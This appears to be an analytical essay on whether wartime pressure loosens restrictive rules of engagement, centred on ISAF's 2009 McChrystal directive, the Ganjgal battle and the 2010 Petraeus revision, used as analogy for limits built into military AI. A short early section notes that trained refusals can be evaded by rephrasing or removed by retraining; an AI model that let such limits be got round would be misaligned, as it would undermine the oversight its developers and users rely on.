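# Wartime pressure to loosen rules of engagement, and what it suggests about limits engineered into military AI

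## Rules of engagement, the law of war and limits built into machines

Rules of engagement are orders that tell armed forces when, where, against whom and with what they may use force. They are subject to the law of war, the binding international rules on armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. A government or commander may make rules of engagement stricter than that law, but never looser. Many have made them stricter to keep a population's support, to stop a war from spreading, or to spare civilians whom the law would allow an attacker to put at risk. In wartime, soldiers who believe the rules get them killed and politicians who believe the rules help the enemy push to loosen them, and commanders have sometimes given way.

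Armed forces now also use machines with built-in limits, such as a gun that fires only inside a marked area or an AI model that declines certain requests. Nobody knows how well those limits would hold in a long war. The history of rules of engagement is one of the few sources of evidence on this question.

### What the law asks of an attack

The usual starting point is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty sets three tests, and an attack must pass all of them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but *General Background and Basic Principles of the Law of Armed Conflict*, the opening chapter of a 2019 manual for its soldiers and marines, covers much of the same material.

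*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A pilot may bomb a lorry carrying shells to the front, but not the civilian bus behind it. Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a house or a school serves the enemy's military action must presume that it does not.

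Even when the target is lawful, *proportionality* prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. A sniper on the roof of a block of flats is a lawful target, but flattening the block with forty residents inside to kill him would fail the test.

*Precautions* are the steps planners must take before an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts change. If destroying a bridge would be equally useful at three in the morning, when it is empty, and at noon, when it is full of market traffic, they must attack at night.

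These rules set no numerical limits. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual describes judgements of proportionality as "difficult and subjective comparisons", and adds that states kept the word "proportionality" out of their treaties because it might suggest a precise balance. Commanders are judged on what they knew at the time, not on what came out later. When the department announced an update to the manual, it also stressed that the law lets commanders act fast on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

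The tests don't depend on the enemy's behaviour either. Under the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, and the US manual makes compliance a matter of policy even when enemy forces break the law. So even if a force's limits put it at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignores them, it can lawfully loosen only those that go beyond what the law requires.

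The law of war sets an outer limit on violence but permits a great deal within it. According to the same manual, military necessity does not require a commander to use only the minimum force a situation needs, and may justify overwhelming force.

### What rules of engagement add

Rules of engagement narrow what the law of war allows. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, gives reasons that have little to do with law: a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion, keep a conflict from escalating, or avoid force that would achieve nothing. Lawyers help draft the rules, but commanders are responsible for them.

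In the United States, rules of engagement start from the Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, much of which is secret. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly blacked-out copy in response to a freedom of information request. The Secretary of Defense approves these rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders then adapt them to a particular war through "supplemental measures". Some measures need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, and others from the combatant commander (the officer in charge of a region, such as the Middle East). Lower-level commanders can approve the rest.

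According to the handbook, the measures reserved for the top of the chain of command are generally permissions to use a weapon or tactic that is otherwise off limits, while those available to subordinate commanders are all restrictions. Subordinate commanders can therefore tighten the rules on their own authority, though they must notify the Secretary of Defense when they do, but they cannot loosen what a superior has set.

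Approval levels also apply to single strikes. A commander may order, for instance, that any strike expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians go to a higher headquarters for approval. This threshold, known as a civilian casualty cut-off, is one case of a numerical limit set by a commander's order.

American rules of engagement are permissive by default. Unless someone has prohibited a weapon or reserved it for higher approval, commanders may use "any lawful weapon or tactic available for mission accomplishment". Any restriction stricter than the law therefore exists because an identifiable person imposed it, and that person, or a superior or successor, can withdraw it without a legislative vote or a change to a treaty.

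Other countries also use rules of engagement. In 2009, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo published a handbook that Cole, a British naval officer, and others prepared as a common reference for any nation. In a coalition, US forces follow the coalition's rules if the Secretary of Defense authorises it, and partner states often add their own conditions, which soldiers call caveats. One operation can therefore be subject to several sets of restrictions, each imposed by a different government.

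The US standing rules preserve a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. According to the handbook, limits on force for the mission have "NO impact on a commander's right and obligation of self-defense". A unit commander may restrain individual soldiers, for example by telling them to hold fire until ordered, but nobody may order the unit as a whole not to defend itself. Trumbull's *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* describes this as a right that militaries around the world recognise, and counts protecting one's own troops among a commander's most important responsibilities. The right also has a practical basis, because few soldiers would obey an order not to return fire, and giving one would undermine the rest of the rules.

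The self-defense exception has no sharp boundary. Under the US rules, an "imminent" use of force need not be immediate, and according to the handbook, the line between defending a unit and pursuing its mission is not always clear. A patrol that walks into a hostile village, for example, is doing both. So when soldiers complain that the rules stop them from defending themselves, the text of the rules is rarely the only cause. Approvals may be slow to arrive, or officers down the chain may have read the rules cautiously.

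### A lawful strike that an order forbids

Suppose three insurgents have been shooting at a patrol from a family house. The patrol has pulled back behind a ridge and is safe. Because the fighters are using the house to fight, it has become a military objective. The commander has watched it for an hour and believes two civilians are still inside. One of the insurgents makes the roadside bombs for the whole district, and no ground force can reach the house before he leaves. The commander chooses the smallest bomb that would be effective. He judges that two civilian deaths, terrible as they are, would not be excessive compared with the advantage of stopping the bomb-maker. Lawyers could dispute that judgement, but assuming it is right, the strike is lawful.

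The commander of the whole campaign might also forbid air strikes on residential compounds except in listed conditions, none of which applies here. If the officer went ahead with the strike, he would disobey an order but would not violate the law of war. Such an order is a restriction above the law, a limit on force that a government or commander adopts as policy although the law would permit more. If the campaign commander drops the order the next morning, the same strike can go ahead even though the law has not changed. A change of that kind is a *loosening*. It may widen what forces can attack, raise the civilian harm that they may accept, or move approval to a lower level.

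Real orders have looked much like this one. The 2009 directive for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, which the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reprints in a case study, allowed air-to-ground munitions and indirect fire against compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". It made an exception for self-defence where no other option would counter the threat. That exception could have permitted the bomb if the patrol had been pinned down in the open with no way out.

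### Limits built into machines

An *engineered limit* is a restriction that a machine enforces directly on its output. A rule of engagement, by contrast, depends on a person to know it, remember it and choose to follow it. Engineered limits come in three forms, which differ in where the restriction is located and what it takes to change it.

A *software check* is code that compares a proposed action with a rule and blocks the action if it breaks the rule. A targeting program might hold a list of hospitals and mosques, measure the distance from each proposed aim point to the nearest one, and block the target if that distance is too short. Anyone who can read the code can see the rule. The check can miss a protected site if the list is incomplete or inaccurate, and an engineer can remove an entry, or the whole check, without changing the rest of the program.

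A *numerical parameter* is a value that the machine uses while it runs: the radius of the area in which it may fire, the hours during which it may operate, or how confident an image classifier must be before the system treats an object as a tank. Changing one figure in a settings file, such as lowering the required confidence from 95 to 80 per cent, widens what the weapon will attack. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander has switched it on, selects and engages any moving object within a given location. The entry separates weapons that do nothing without a human act ("in the loop") from those that a person supervises and can override ("on the loop") and those that pick and attack targets by themselves after activation ("out of the loop"). It puts the sentry gun in the last group. A person may still be able to step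 in, but a human's ability to monitor and react, in the entry's words, "pales in comparison to the machine". An order to the gun's operator comes too late to govern any single shot, so if a commander wants the gun to observe a restriction stricter than the law requires, somebody has to set it before the gun is switched on.

A *trained refusal* is found in AI models that answer requests in ordinary language. The developer trains the model on examples and feedback until it declines certain requests, such as help with choosing people to kill. The tendency to refuse is spread across the many numbers that training has adjusted, rather than written in a line of code, so it holds only with some probability. The model may decline a harmless request, or comply with a forbidden one phrased differently. To remove the refusal reliably, someone usually has to train the model further or replace it with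 another version, which takes more skill than editing a settings file.

A supplier's *usage policy* is a separate set of written terms, binding by contract, on what customers may do with a model. Suppose the terms forbid using the model to select targets, and an officer asks it for a list of targets. If the model produces the list, the customer has broken the agreement and the supplier can complain, suspend the service or go to court, but nothing built into the model prevented it. A model can also refuse a task that the contract allows.

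Suppliers' terms matter more for AI than for most military equipment because of where the technology comes from. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) notes that commercial firms fund and develop most AI for civilian customers, while other military technologies grew out of national security needs and federal money. A restriction on a military AI model may therefore come from a company outside the chain of command. A general cannot lift it by issuing a new order, but a government can bargain with the company, pressure it, or buy from a competitor.

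### The inference from rules to machines

Someone who knows the history of rules of engagement might predict a short life for limits on military AI. Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Restrictive rules of engagement provoke pressure in war.
2. That pressure loosens them.
3. Engineered limits resemble such rules in the respects that matter.
4. So engineered limits would be loosened too.

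Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Orders, investigations, hearings and surveys can show that restrictions provoke pressure to loosen them. In a 2016 article reprinted in the ICRC case study, David Petraeus, who took command in Afghanistan in 2010, and Christopher Kolenda describe the disagreement. Some people hold that protecting civilians beyond what the law requires restricts soldiers needlessly and could endanger them, while others want armed forces to go well past the legal minimum. Surveys can measure how many soldiers and voters take each side. Casualty statistics can be used to check whether restrictions do endanger soldiers, but not to measure how much protest they provoke. There can be an uproar over a restriction that causes no soldiers' deaths if the troops believe it does, and little protest over one that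 does cause them.

To show that pressure loosens rules, one needs the rules from before and after, and some reason to think that pressure caused the change, since a new president, a new enemy or a new kind of fighting can also change them. Secrecy makes this harder because even the public version of the 2009 directive leaves out the exact conditions under which a strike on a compound was allowed. An outsider may therefore learn that a rule changed without learning by how much. A list of famous disputes will also make restrictions look more fragile than they are, because a restriction that everyone accepted for years produces no hearings and few headlines.

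The claim that limits built into machines resemble rules of engagement rests on argument, because no statistic can settle which points of comparison matter. Plausible ones are who can change the limit, how long a change takes, whether anyone outside would notice it, and whether the limit allows self-defence. A numerical parameter and a trained refusal could easily differ on all four.

If wartime pressure loosens restrictive rules of engagement only some of the time, then even a perfect analogy between those rules and engineered limits would support only the prediction that engineered limits give way some of the time. Direct evidence about machines would be more valuable than any analogy, but there is little of it. The closest is the dispute of 2025 and 2026 over what military customers may do with commercial AI models. That dispute is mainly about usage policies, so it is only indirect evidence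 about limits built into the models.

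## The 2009 Afghanistan directive, the complaints against it and the 2010 revision

In July 2009 the commander of the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan restricted air strikes more tightly than the law of war required. Thirteen months later, after soldiers, a bereaved father and members of Congress had complained, his successor rewrote the order. Parts of both texts are public, as are testimony and investigators' findings from the period. The episode is therefore useful for checking whether restrictions provoke pressure and whether that pressure loosens them, which are two steps of the inference about machines.

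### Civilian deaths in 2008 and the bombing of Garani

The coalition was the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which operated in Afghanistan until 2014. According to United Nations figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to limit airstrikes in Afghanistan to help reduce civilian deaths*, US and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 64 per cent of them (about 530) in air strikes. Insurgents killed another 1,160. But Petraeus and Kolenda, in the 2016 article that the ICRC reprints, attribute the 828 deaths to international forces alone. They add that the Taliban used such deaths for propaganda and recruiting, and that Afghans were reportedly losing faith in their government and in the foreign mission.

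Late in 2008, General David McKiernan, then the commander of ISAF, told his officers to "minimize the need to resort to deadly force". His order did not prevent the bombing of Garani, a village in Farah province, on 4 May 2009. U.S. Central Command (2009), which was in charge of American forces in the region, published a summary of its investigation that June.

About 200 Afghan soldiers and police set out for the village with a few coalition advisers after reports that up to 300 Taliban fighters were massing there. A Marine commander had advised them to spend a few days planning first. The Taliban ambushed them, and Marines came to their aid. In daylight, F/A-18F jets made four strikes, which the commander on the ground watched directly and which killed no civilians. After dark, a B-1B bomber took over. Its crew followed groups of adults moving quickly and at even intervals across rough ground,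 then bombed the buildings where they gathered.

Investigators thought the B-1B's first strike had killed only fighters. In the second, the crew dropped four bombs, two of them weighing 2,000 pounds, on buildings more than a kilometre from coalition troops. In the third, it dropped another 2,000-pound bomb on a building that a group had entered while moving away from those troops. Neither the crew nor the ground commander could tell whether civilians were already inside these buildings. The investigators estimated about 26 civilians had died, but did not rule out more. The Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission put the number as high as 86, in a report the investigators called balanced and thorough.

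The investigators concluded that every strike had complied with the law of war, but that the three B-1B strikes had departed from some of the guidance in force. They judged that this departure probably caused the civilian deaths. At Garani, then, ISAF already had orders that were stricter than the law, and people in the field did not fully follow them. The investigators asked for clearer guidance that would cover self-defence as well as planned operations, and for retraining of everyone who would have to apply it. They did not recommend cutting back close air support, meaning air strikes called in to help troops fighting nearby.

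### What McChrystal ordered

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates replaced McKiernan with General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in June 2009. Felter and Shapiro (2017) point out in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* that McChrystal had no general aversion to force. In Iraq he had led the special operations units that hunted insurgent leaders. But he had concluded that ISAF would lose the support of the Afghan population if it kept using its power in the same way.

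McChrystal issued a *tactical directive*, a commander's written guidance on how his troops should use force in a campaign. Troops read it together with the rules of engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times, the directive left the rules of engagement unchanged. Under those rules, pilots already had to try low passes or marking rockets before they bombed. Most people who later complained about "the rules of engagement" were objecting to the directive.

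The released text, which the ICRC dates to 2 July 2009, opens with McChrystal's argument that ISAF would win by separating the insurgents from the population, not by killing large numbers of Taliban. A unit that killed the fighters in a village and turned the village against the coalition would have won tactically but lost strategically. McChrystal acknowledged that civilian harm was also a legal and moral matter, but he called it "an overarching operational issue". Because he justified his policy mainly as a way to win, someone who believed that the restrictions were losing the war could dispute them on his own terms.

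Besides limiting the bombing and shelling of residential compounds, the directive restricted who could enter Afghan buildings. Afghan forces were to carry out every entry into a house. ISAF troops could not enter or fire on a mosque or other religious or historical site except in self-defence.

ISAF's spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, told the Los Angeles Times that troops who were under fire and in danger of being killed should deal with the threat as best they could, with ground forces or aircraft. But if fighters were in a building, nobody knew whether civilians were there too, and the troops could move away safely, they should do so. A member of McChrystal's staff accepted that some insurgents would escape and fight again.

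McChrystal also admitted in writing that restraint "entails risks to our troops", but he argued that an alienated population would create far greater risks for them. Opponents of the directive therefore did not have to prove that it put soldiers in some danger. They disputed whether the later benefit was real and whether soldiers should have to take risks beforehand to achieve it.

ISAF deleted the conditions for striking a compound from the public version of the directive, along with the options a commander had to rule out before relying on the self-defence exception. Without these details, an outsider often cannot tell whether an officer who refused a strike was obeying the directive or applying stricter limits than it required.

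Even the full text left much to individual judgement. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right amount of force for every situation and that he expected troops to "internalize" his intent. He told leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" the use of close air support against places where civilians were likely to die, but the released text contained no standard for how much limiting was enough.

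### John Bernard's letters

John Bernard, a retired Marine first sergeant from Maine, began writing to his representatives in Congress within days of the new restrictions. According to Stars and Stripes (2009), he called the rules "nothing less than disgraceful, immoral and fatal" for the troops. His son Joshua, a Marine lance corporal fighting in Helmand province, told him by telephone that commanders were denying requests for fire. CBS News' *Fallen Marine's Father Wants Change In Afghanistan* reports that Bernard got little response from the lawmakers.

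Insurgents killed Joshua Bernard in an ambush on 14 August 2009. Three weeks later the Associated Press published photographs of him dying, although his father and Gates had asked it not to, and the letters became national news. In September, Senator Susan Collins of Maine asked Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to examine the father's concerns. She told the Bangor Daily News (2009) that he found the aim of sparing Afghan civilians commendable but thought it put American troops at far greater risk. The following year, Walter Jones cited an article about the case, headlined "Caution Killed My Son", in *Afghanistan War Powers Resolution*, a speech to the House of Representatives.

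Bernard, who had spent 26 years in the Marines, wrote his first letters five weeks before his son died, so grief cannot explain them. They are good evidence that the directive itself quickly provoked opposition, but they do little to show that it caused his son's death. Bernard believed that Afghans working with the Marines had tipped off the ambushers. He blamed this on the whole strategy of winning over the population, but a looser rule on air strikes would not have prevented a tip-off.

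The timing also helps explain the political pressure. Bernard made the same complaint in July and September, but a senator raised it with the country's most senior officer only after a death and a set of photographs that came in between.

### The battle of Ganjgal

On 8 September 2009, about 90 Afghan soldiers and border police walked up the Ganjgal valley, near the Pakistani border, with roughly a dozen American trainers. Village elders had publicly disavowed the Taliban, and the force planned to search the village and then meet the elders. Just after dawn, insurgents in the village and on the surrounding mountainsides opened fire with mortars, rocket-propelled grenades and machine guns. Five Americans, eight Afghan soldiers and an Afghan interpreter died, one of the Americans from his wounds a month later.

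Critics of the directive have treated the battle of Ganjgal as proof of its effect on troops under fire. The Washington Times (2013) called the battle a "stark example". The critics rely mainly on the account of Captain William Swenson, an Army adviser to the border police who later received the Medal of Honor for his actions that day. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013) summarises the statements he gave to investigators within eight days of the battle.

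Swenson said that the directive had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult fire missions. The command post of Task Force Chosin, the battalion responsible for the area, refused his requests, saying that civilians and their buildings were too close. A fellow officer called seven times for smoke shells before he received any. Swenson heard at least three times that helicopters were another 15 minutes away. Without smoke to hide them, he and the men around him could not break away, and the insurgents outflanked them. He said most of the casualties came as they withdrew in the open.

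Another soldier similarly complained to the investigators that lawyers were making tactical decisions, but added that he had "never heard of a rule" against firing on a house from which someone was shooting. He was criticizing the way officers had applied the rules as much as the rules themselves.

After an initial investigation into the deaths, Major General Curtis Scaparrotti, who commanded American forces in eastern Afghanistan, ordered a joint Army and Marine inquiry into leaders' decisions. The McClatchy newspapers, whose reporter had been with the trainers in the valley, obtained the second inquiry's executive summary and described it in a report that Truthout republished as *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*.

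The two colonels who ran the inquiry blamed the command post. The base commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. The two majors who should have been in charge were not continually present, and for more than four hours they left the post to a captain who had already worked the night shift. Gunners fired four artillery salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective. From 6.39 in the morning until 4.15 in the afternoon, the post authorised no more.

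A helicopter gunship was minutes away, but an officer refused to send it because the request had not come through his brigade headquarters and the aircraft was assigned to another operation. The colonels called his decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" and devastating in its effect. They judged it highly probable that four of the Americans died during the hour or more it took to authorise air support and get it to the scene. The majors also decided not to send a relief force into the valley. Three officers received reprimands.

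The investigating colonels also concluded that the directive was not the reason for the lack of artillery support, although officers involved in the battle had believed that it was.

### How far the Ganjgal finding can be trusted

Internal military investigators can question everyone involved and read classified orders, so they are good at establishing who was in the room, when a request arrived and how many shells the gunners fired. The colonels could also compare the refusals with the full directive, including the conditions that the public has never seen. The released part already supports their conclusion, because McChrystal had written the self-defence exception for troops pinned down with no safe way out. The helicopter was refused on grounds of procedure and an existing assignment, so that failure is hard to attribute to a rule about civilians.

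Motive is much harder to establish. One of the majors gave several reasons for denying artillery: he did not know where friendly troops were, the radio messages were garbled, the requests were inaccurate or incomplete, and the targets were close to the village. Under the directive, he was supposed to worry about the last of these. He may have meant it, or he may have given it as the most respectable explanation after neglecting his post. The colonels could reject the directive as the cause of the failure, but they could not tell from the radio logs whether it had made a distracted officer slightly quicker to refuse.

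The investigators' position is also a reason for some caution. They reported to Scaparrotti, whose troops served under McChrystal, and blaming absent majors was less awkward for the command than blaming its new policy. No evidence has emerged that this influenced them, and a joint inquiry with a Marine colonel was less likely to protect an Army battalion. But the public record is less detailed than the investigation. Combined Joint Task Force-82's official announcement, *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010), does not mention the directive. It attributes the delay in support to the severity of the situation and to planning that left out the appropriate people, whereas Swenson had said that the fire support plan failed in its execution.

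The Inspector General's review covered only what had happened to Swenson's medal, so it is not a second opinion on the battle. The first recommendation had gone missing, and people had told Swenson that his criticism of the rules had made him "powerful enemies". Swenson declined to name the senior officials involved. The reviewers blamed a disorganised awards office and found no evidence that any senior official had lost or destroyed the papers.

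The directive probably did not forbid the fire that the trainers needed at Ganjgal, and the absence of competent leaders probably explains most of what went wrong. The directive may still have made officers more hesitant. One of Swenson's statements supports a mixed explanation. He said that Task Force Chosin "started using fires more liberally" after the battle, although McChrystal had not changed the directive in the meantime. If he was right, the battalion had been free to approve more fire all along.

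### Soldiers' accounts and the restraint medal

Other accounts come closer to showing the directive working as intended. A Ranger company commander told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a two-storey compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon's grenades, machine guns and shoulder-fired rockets failed to overcome the men behind the compound's thick walls, so it asked for a Hellfire missile from an Apache helicopter. Headquarters refused and told the platoon to withdraw. The Rangers were able to leave, which is what Smith had said troops should do when they could. This case is better evidence of what troops were meant to give up under the directive than Ganjgal, where the troops were trapped.

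A senior British non-commissioned officer in Sangin, in Helmand, agreed that foreign forces had killed too many civilians, but complained that "we are not allowed to shoot back". Such an instruction would have contradicted the released text of the directive. In the spring of 2010, an American officer asked how long ISAF could keep losing small engagements in pursuit of a strategic victory. These are individual recollections, most of them anonymous, and they don't show how often commanders refused support. But Felter, who had led the ISAF advisory team that explained McChrystal's intent to the troops, had little reason to exaggerate the resistance to it.

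Some units accepted the policy. In January 2010, in Helmand's Garmsir district, a crowd angry at a rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran threw rocks and bricks at Marines, giving several of them concussions. The Marines did not escalate, although their rules would have allowed it, and the crowd dispersed after learning that the Taliban had planted the rumour. Over the following months, local people gave the battalion many tips about buried bombs, and its commanders attributed the tips to good relations with the population. It is impossible to say whether that day's restraint led to them. McChrystal later observed that troops who had spent a long time among Afghans understood the policy best.

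ISAF called this behaviour "courageous restraint" and in spring 2010 considered creating an award for it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Major General Nick Carter, the British commander of coalition troops in the south, proposed the award in mid-April, and McChrystal was reviewing how it might work. *"Courageous Restraint" Medal* (Duck of Minerva, 2010) quotes an ISAF spokesman as saying that nobody had made a decision, but that holding fire at risk to oneself could take as much discipline and courage as the acts that normally earn medals.

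Critics ridiculed the proposal. The Washington Times (2010) argued in an editorial that a medal for not killing civilians would suggest to Afghans that Americans rarely behaved decently. By July a chain email was claiming that the Obama administration had created the medal, and hinting that most recipients had received it posthumously. Snopes, a fact-checking site, rated the claim false. The medal proposal never won wider support within ISAF.

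The proposed medal was meant to change what soldiers admired, in forces that had traditionally rewarded aggression against the enemy. It would not have restricted anyone. Its failure suggests that McChrystal had changed his troops' orders faster than their sense of what a good soldier does.

### How subordinate commanders made the rule stricter

McChrystal lost his command in June 2010 because *Rolling Stone* had published his staff's disparaging remarks about American political leaders, a matter unrelated to air strikes. President Obama nominated David Petraeus to replace him. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of General David H. Petraeus* (2010), the transcript of the confirmation hearing, shows that Petraeus brought up the directive himself in his opening statement. He assured the parents of soldiers that he saw a "moral imperative" to use every available means to protect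 troops in trouble. He said he knew of soldiers' concerns about how officers were applying the directive and promised to look hard at the issue.

When Senator Jack Reed asked him to elaborate, Petraeus defended the policy's aim. He said that bombing a house without knowing who is inside can kill many innocent people at once, and that he would keep trying to minimize civilian deaths. But he wanted to be certain that leaders at some levels were not making the rules "more bureaucratic or more restrictive than necessary".

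After he took command, Petraeus reviewed the directives and concluded that some commanders below the head of ISAF had been adding their own restrictions. He and Kolenda write that the orders themselves were "generally sound". They do not list the added restrictions or say how many commanders imposed them. The conclusion was convenient for Petraeus, since it let him answer the soldiers without repudiating a policy he supported, but other evidence supports it. Swenson described a battalion that fired more freely under an unchanged directive, and Felter and Shapiro write that soldiers resisted the policy "at least as interpreted by their immediate chain of command".

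American practice made such additions easy, since subordinate commanders can normally tighten a superior's rules but not loosen them. Suppose ISAF allows a strike once a battalion commander is satisfied that a house holds no civilians. A cautious brigade commander insists on approving each request himself. To avoid being overruled, the battalion commander forwards only requests that come with clear video. When a platoon requests a strike and there is no video, the duty officer refuses. The platoon is then under a much stricter rule than ISAF wrote, even though everyone has obeyed the directive.

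Officers also had personal reasons for caution. A Ranger commander who served in Afghanistan in 2010 told Felter and Shapiro that his men complied in large part because they feared getting their unit into trouble with ISAF's leadership and causing the whole task force to be shut down. He complained that once his men had left a target, anyone could say anything about the raid, and that inquiries by President Hamid Karzai usually reinforced the worst version.

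A raid in Ghazni province that year shows why they worried. According to the Rangers' own inquiry, some of their bullets passed through a fighter who was shooting at them and hit a woman they could not see behind him. Afghan presidential investigators concluded that the Americans had been in no danger and that no Taliban had been there.

An officer who approved a strike that killed a family could expect an inquiry, perhaps a presidential one, while an officer who refused a strike would usually hear no more about it. Refusals did lead to reprimands at Ganjgal, but only after 14 people had died. Distance also made refusal easier, because an officer in a command post knew less about the danger to a patrol than the patrol did. McChrystal's instruction to "scrutinize and limit" gave every officer in the chain of command a reason to add a margin of safety, and the soldier at the end of the chain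 could not easily tell who had added what.

### The directive of August 2010

Petraeus issued a new directive on 1 August 2010, and ISAF (2010) published parts of it three days later with a list of the changes. ISAF described the new directive as a refinement that kept much of the old one and cleared up "misperceptions". The table compares the released parts.

| Subject | McChrystal, July 2009 | Petraeus, August 2010 | Apparent direction |
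|---|---|---|---|
| Power of subordinates to tighten the rule | No stated bar; leaders at all levels must "scrutinize and limit" force | Subordinates may not add restrictions without Petraeus's approval | Looser in practice |
| Bombing and shelling | Allowed against residential compounds only under secret conditions | The approving commander must find that no civilians are present; if nobody can assess this, two secret exceptions apply, both concerning risk to ISAF and Afghan forces | As strict or stricter |
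| Ruined or previously bombed buildings | No mention | Their condition is irrelevant; what matters is whether civilians may be there | Stricter or clearer |
| Self-defence | Commanders may protect their troops if no other option will counter the threat | The same exception, plus an order to reinforce the right and obligation of self-defence, including defence of Afghan partners | Same rule, more emphasis |
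| Risk to troops | Restraint carries risk, but an alienated population carries more | Protecting civilians and supporting troops in trouble are both moral imperatives | More weight on troops |
| Afghan forces | Afghans make the entry into houses and conduct searches of mosques | Afghan forces join every operation and patrol; exceptions go to the approving authority | More demanding overall |

The public texts suggest that Petraeus tightened the rule on bombing, but the stricter requirement may already have been in McChrystal's classified text. Petraeus's public text requires a finding that no civilians are present, which McChrystal's does not, and the requirement is not limited to residential compounds. However, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2009 that McChrystal's order told commanders to use several intelligence sources to make sure that buildings in a target area were clear of civilians.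 The exceptions in both directives remain secret, and a small change in their wording could matter more to a soldier than anything in the released pages.

### Whether the revision was a loosening

Reporters read the same document differently. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*, a Reuters report, said that the directive could make air strikes easier to use. US officials had told Reuters that some troops, out of caution, had avoided calling in aircraft even when it was appropriate, and that the clarification might address this. Felter and Shapiro partly support this reading. In their view, Petraeus thought that restrictions on tactical force had gone too far and tried to shift the balance of risk between Afghan civilians and American troops.

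The Spokesman-Review's *Petraeus affirms restrictions* gave the opposite account. It reported that Petraeus had renewed McChrystal's ban on artillery and air strikes in virtually the same language, allowing them only when a commander knew that no civilians would be harmed. He had also told troops to take Afghan forces with them everywhere. Many soldiers had hoped for more freedom to use air power, and the newspaper thought the order was unlikely to satisfy them. Felter and Shapiro also see more continuity than difference between the two generals.

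None of the released clauses loosened ISAF's own rule. The text of the 2010 directive was at least as strict as that of the 2009 directive.

The revision loosened the rules for a platoon whose brigade or battalion had added its own conditions. Those conditions now needed Petraeus's approval, and without it the platoon could get strikes that its commanders had been refusing. The effect would have varied from unit to unit, depending on how much each commander had added and how quickly he gave it up. McChrystal had limited only the use of force, while Petraeus also limited how far commanders could tighten the rules. Both readings of the revision are therefore partly right, because the written rule stayed in place but some soldiers operated under less strict rules than before.

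Pressure contributed to the change. Petraeus and Kolenda describe "substantial concern on the ground" that efforts to spare civilians were limiting the protection of troops. They recall that senators asked Petraeus about it, and they present the ban on added restrictions as his response. Other factors also contributed. The *Rolling Stone* article had led to the appointment of a new commander, who would probably have reviewed his predecessor's orders anyway, and American deaths were rising as more troops arrived. But the complaints help explain why Petraeus chose to ban added restrictions.

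Petraeus had the authority to withdraw the restriction altogether, and he had reasons to consider it, since Congress was worried and soldiers wanted more air power. He kept it because he agreed with McChrystal that every Afghan civilian death made the war harder to win. His belief in its military purpose gave the restriction some protection that a purely humanitarian rule might have lacked.

Some of the pressure was for tighter limits. In February 2013, President Karzai barred Afghan forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas after ten civilians died in a strike that those forces had requested. According to the Washington Post report that the ICRC reprints, General Joseph Dunford, who by then led ISAF, supported the ban and said the coalition could operate effectively under it.

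## What casualty statistics show about the cost of the restrictions

McChrystal made two predictions that casualty figures can partly test. He expected tighter limits on force to spare Afghan civilians, and he expected any added danger to his troops to be smaller than the danger of fighting among people who had turned against them. Critics said the directive put troops in more danger overall, and some blamed it for a steep rise in American deaths.

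Death counts can't settle either question without a denominator. An army that doubles in size and fights twice as often will probably kill more civilians and lose more soldiers, even if its rules stay the same. The results below therefore depend heavily on what each researcher divided by and which periods they compared.

### Civilian casualties around the time of the directive

Using ISAF's records from January 2009 to January 2010, Felter and Shapiro calculated that ISAF killed or wounded about four civilians per hundred combat incidents before the directive and about two per hundred afterwards. Insurgents caused about 15 civilian casualties per hundred incidents throughout the period.

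The fall in ISAF's figure is more convincing because the insurgents' figure held steady. If the fighting had moved away from villages, both would probably have dropped. However, units that knew their commander cared about civilian casualties had a reason to under-report the ones they caused, and ISAF's tracking cell relied on their reports.

The timing is a bigger problem, because the decline began in late May 2009, more than a month before McChrystal issued the directive and before he had taken command. The directive may have kept the decline going, but it cannot have started it. Felter and Shapiro link the decline to the moment when ISAF's commander began describing civilian casualties as a threat to the mission. Officers may also have been reacting to the outcry over Garani, or to the news in early May that Gates wanted McKiernan to resign.

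Averaging may also explain when the decline began. Felter and Shapiro's graph shows a four-week moving average, so one day with unusually high casualties raises the line for about four weeks, until that day drops out of the average. If ISAF's records included the bombing of Garani on 4 May, the line would have fallen around the end of the month even if troops were fighting exactly as before. This would not explain why the ratio stayed low for the rest of the year, but it makes the starting date of the decline hard to interpret.

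The series also covers only about six months before the directive, mostly in winter and spring, when insurgents fight less. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010) accounted for the seasons better. A team led from Harvard conducted the study with support from McChrystal and Petraeus, and visited Afghanistan twice that year. Officials blacked out most of the charts before releasing the study, but many of the conclusions are legible.

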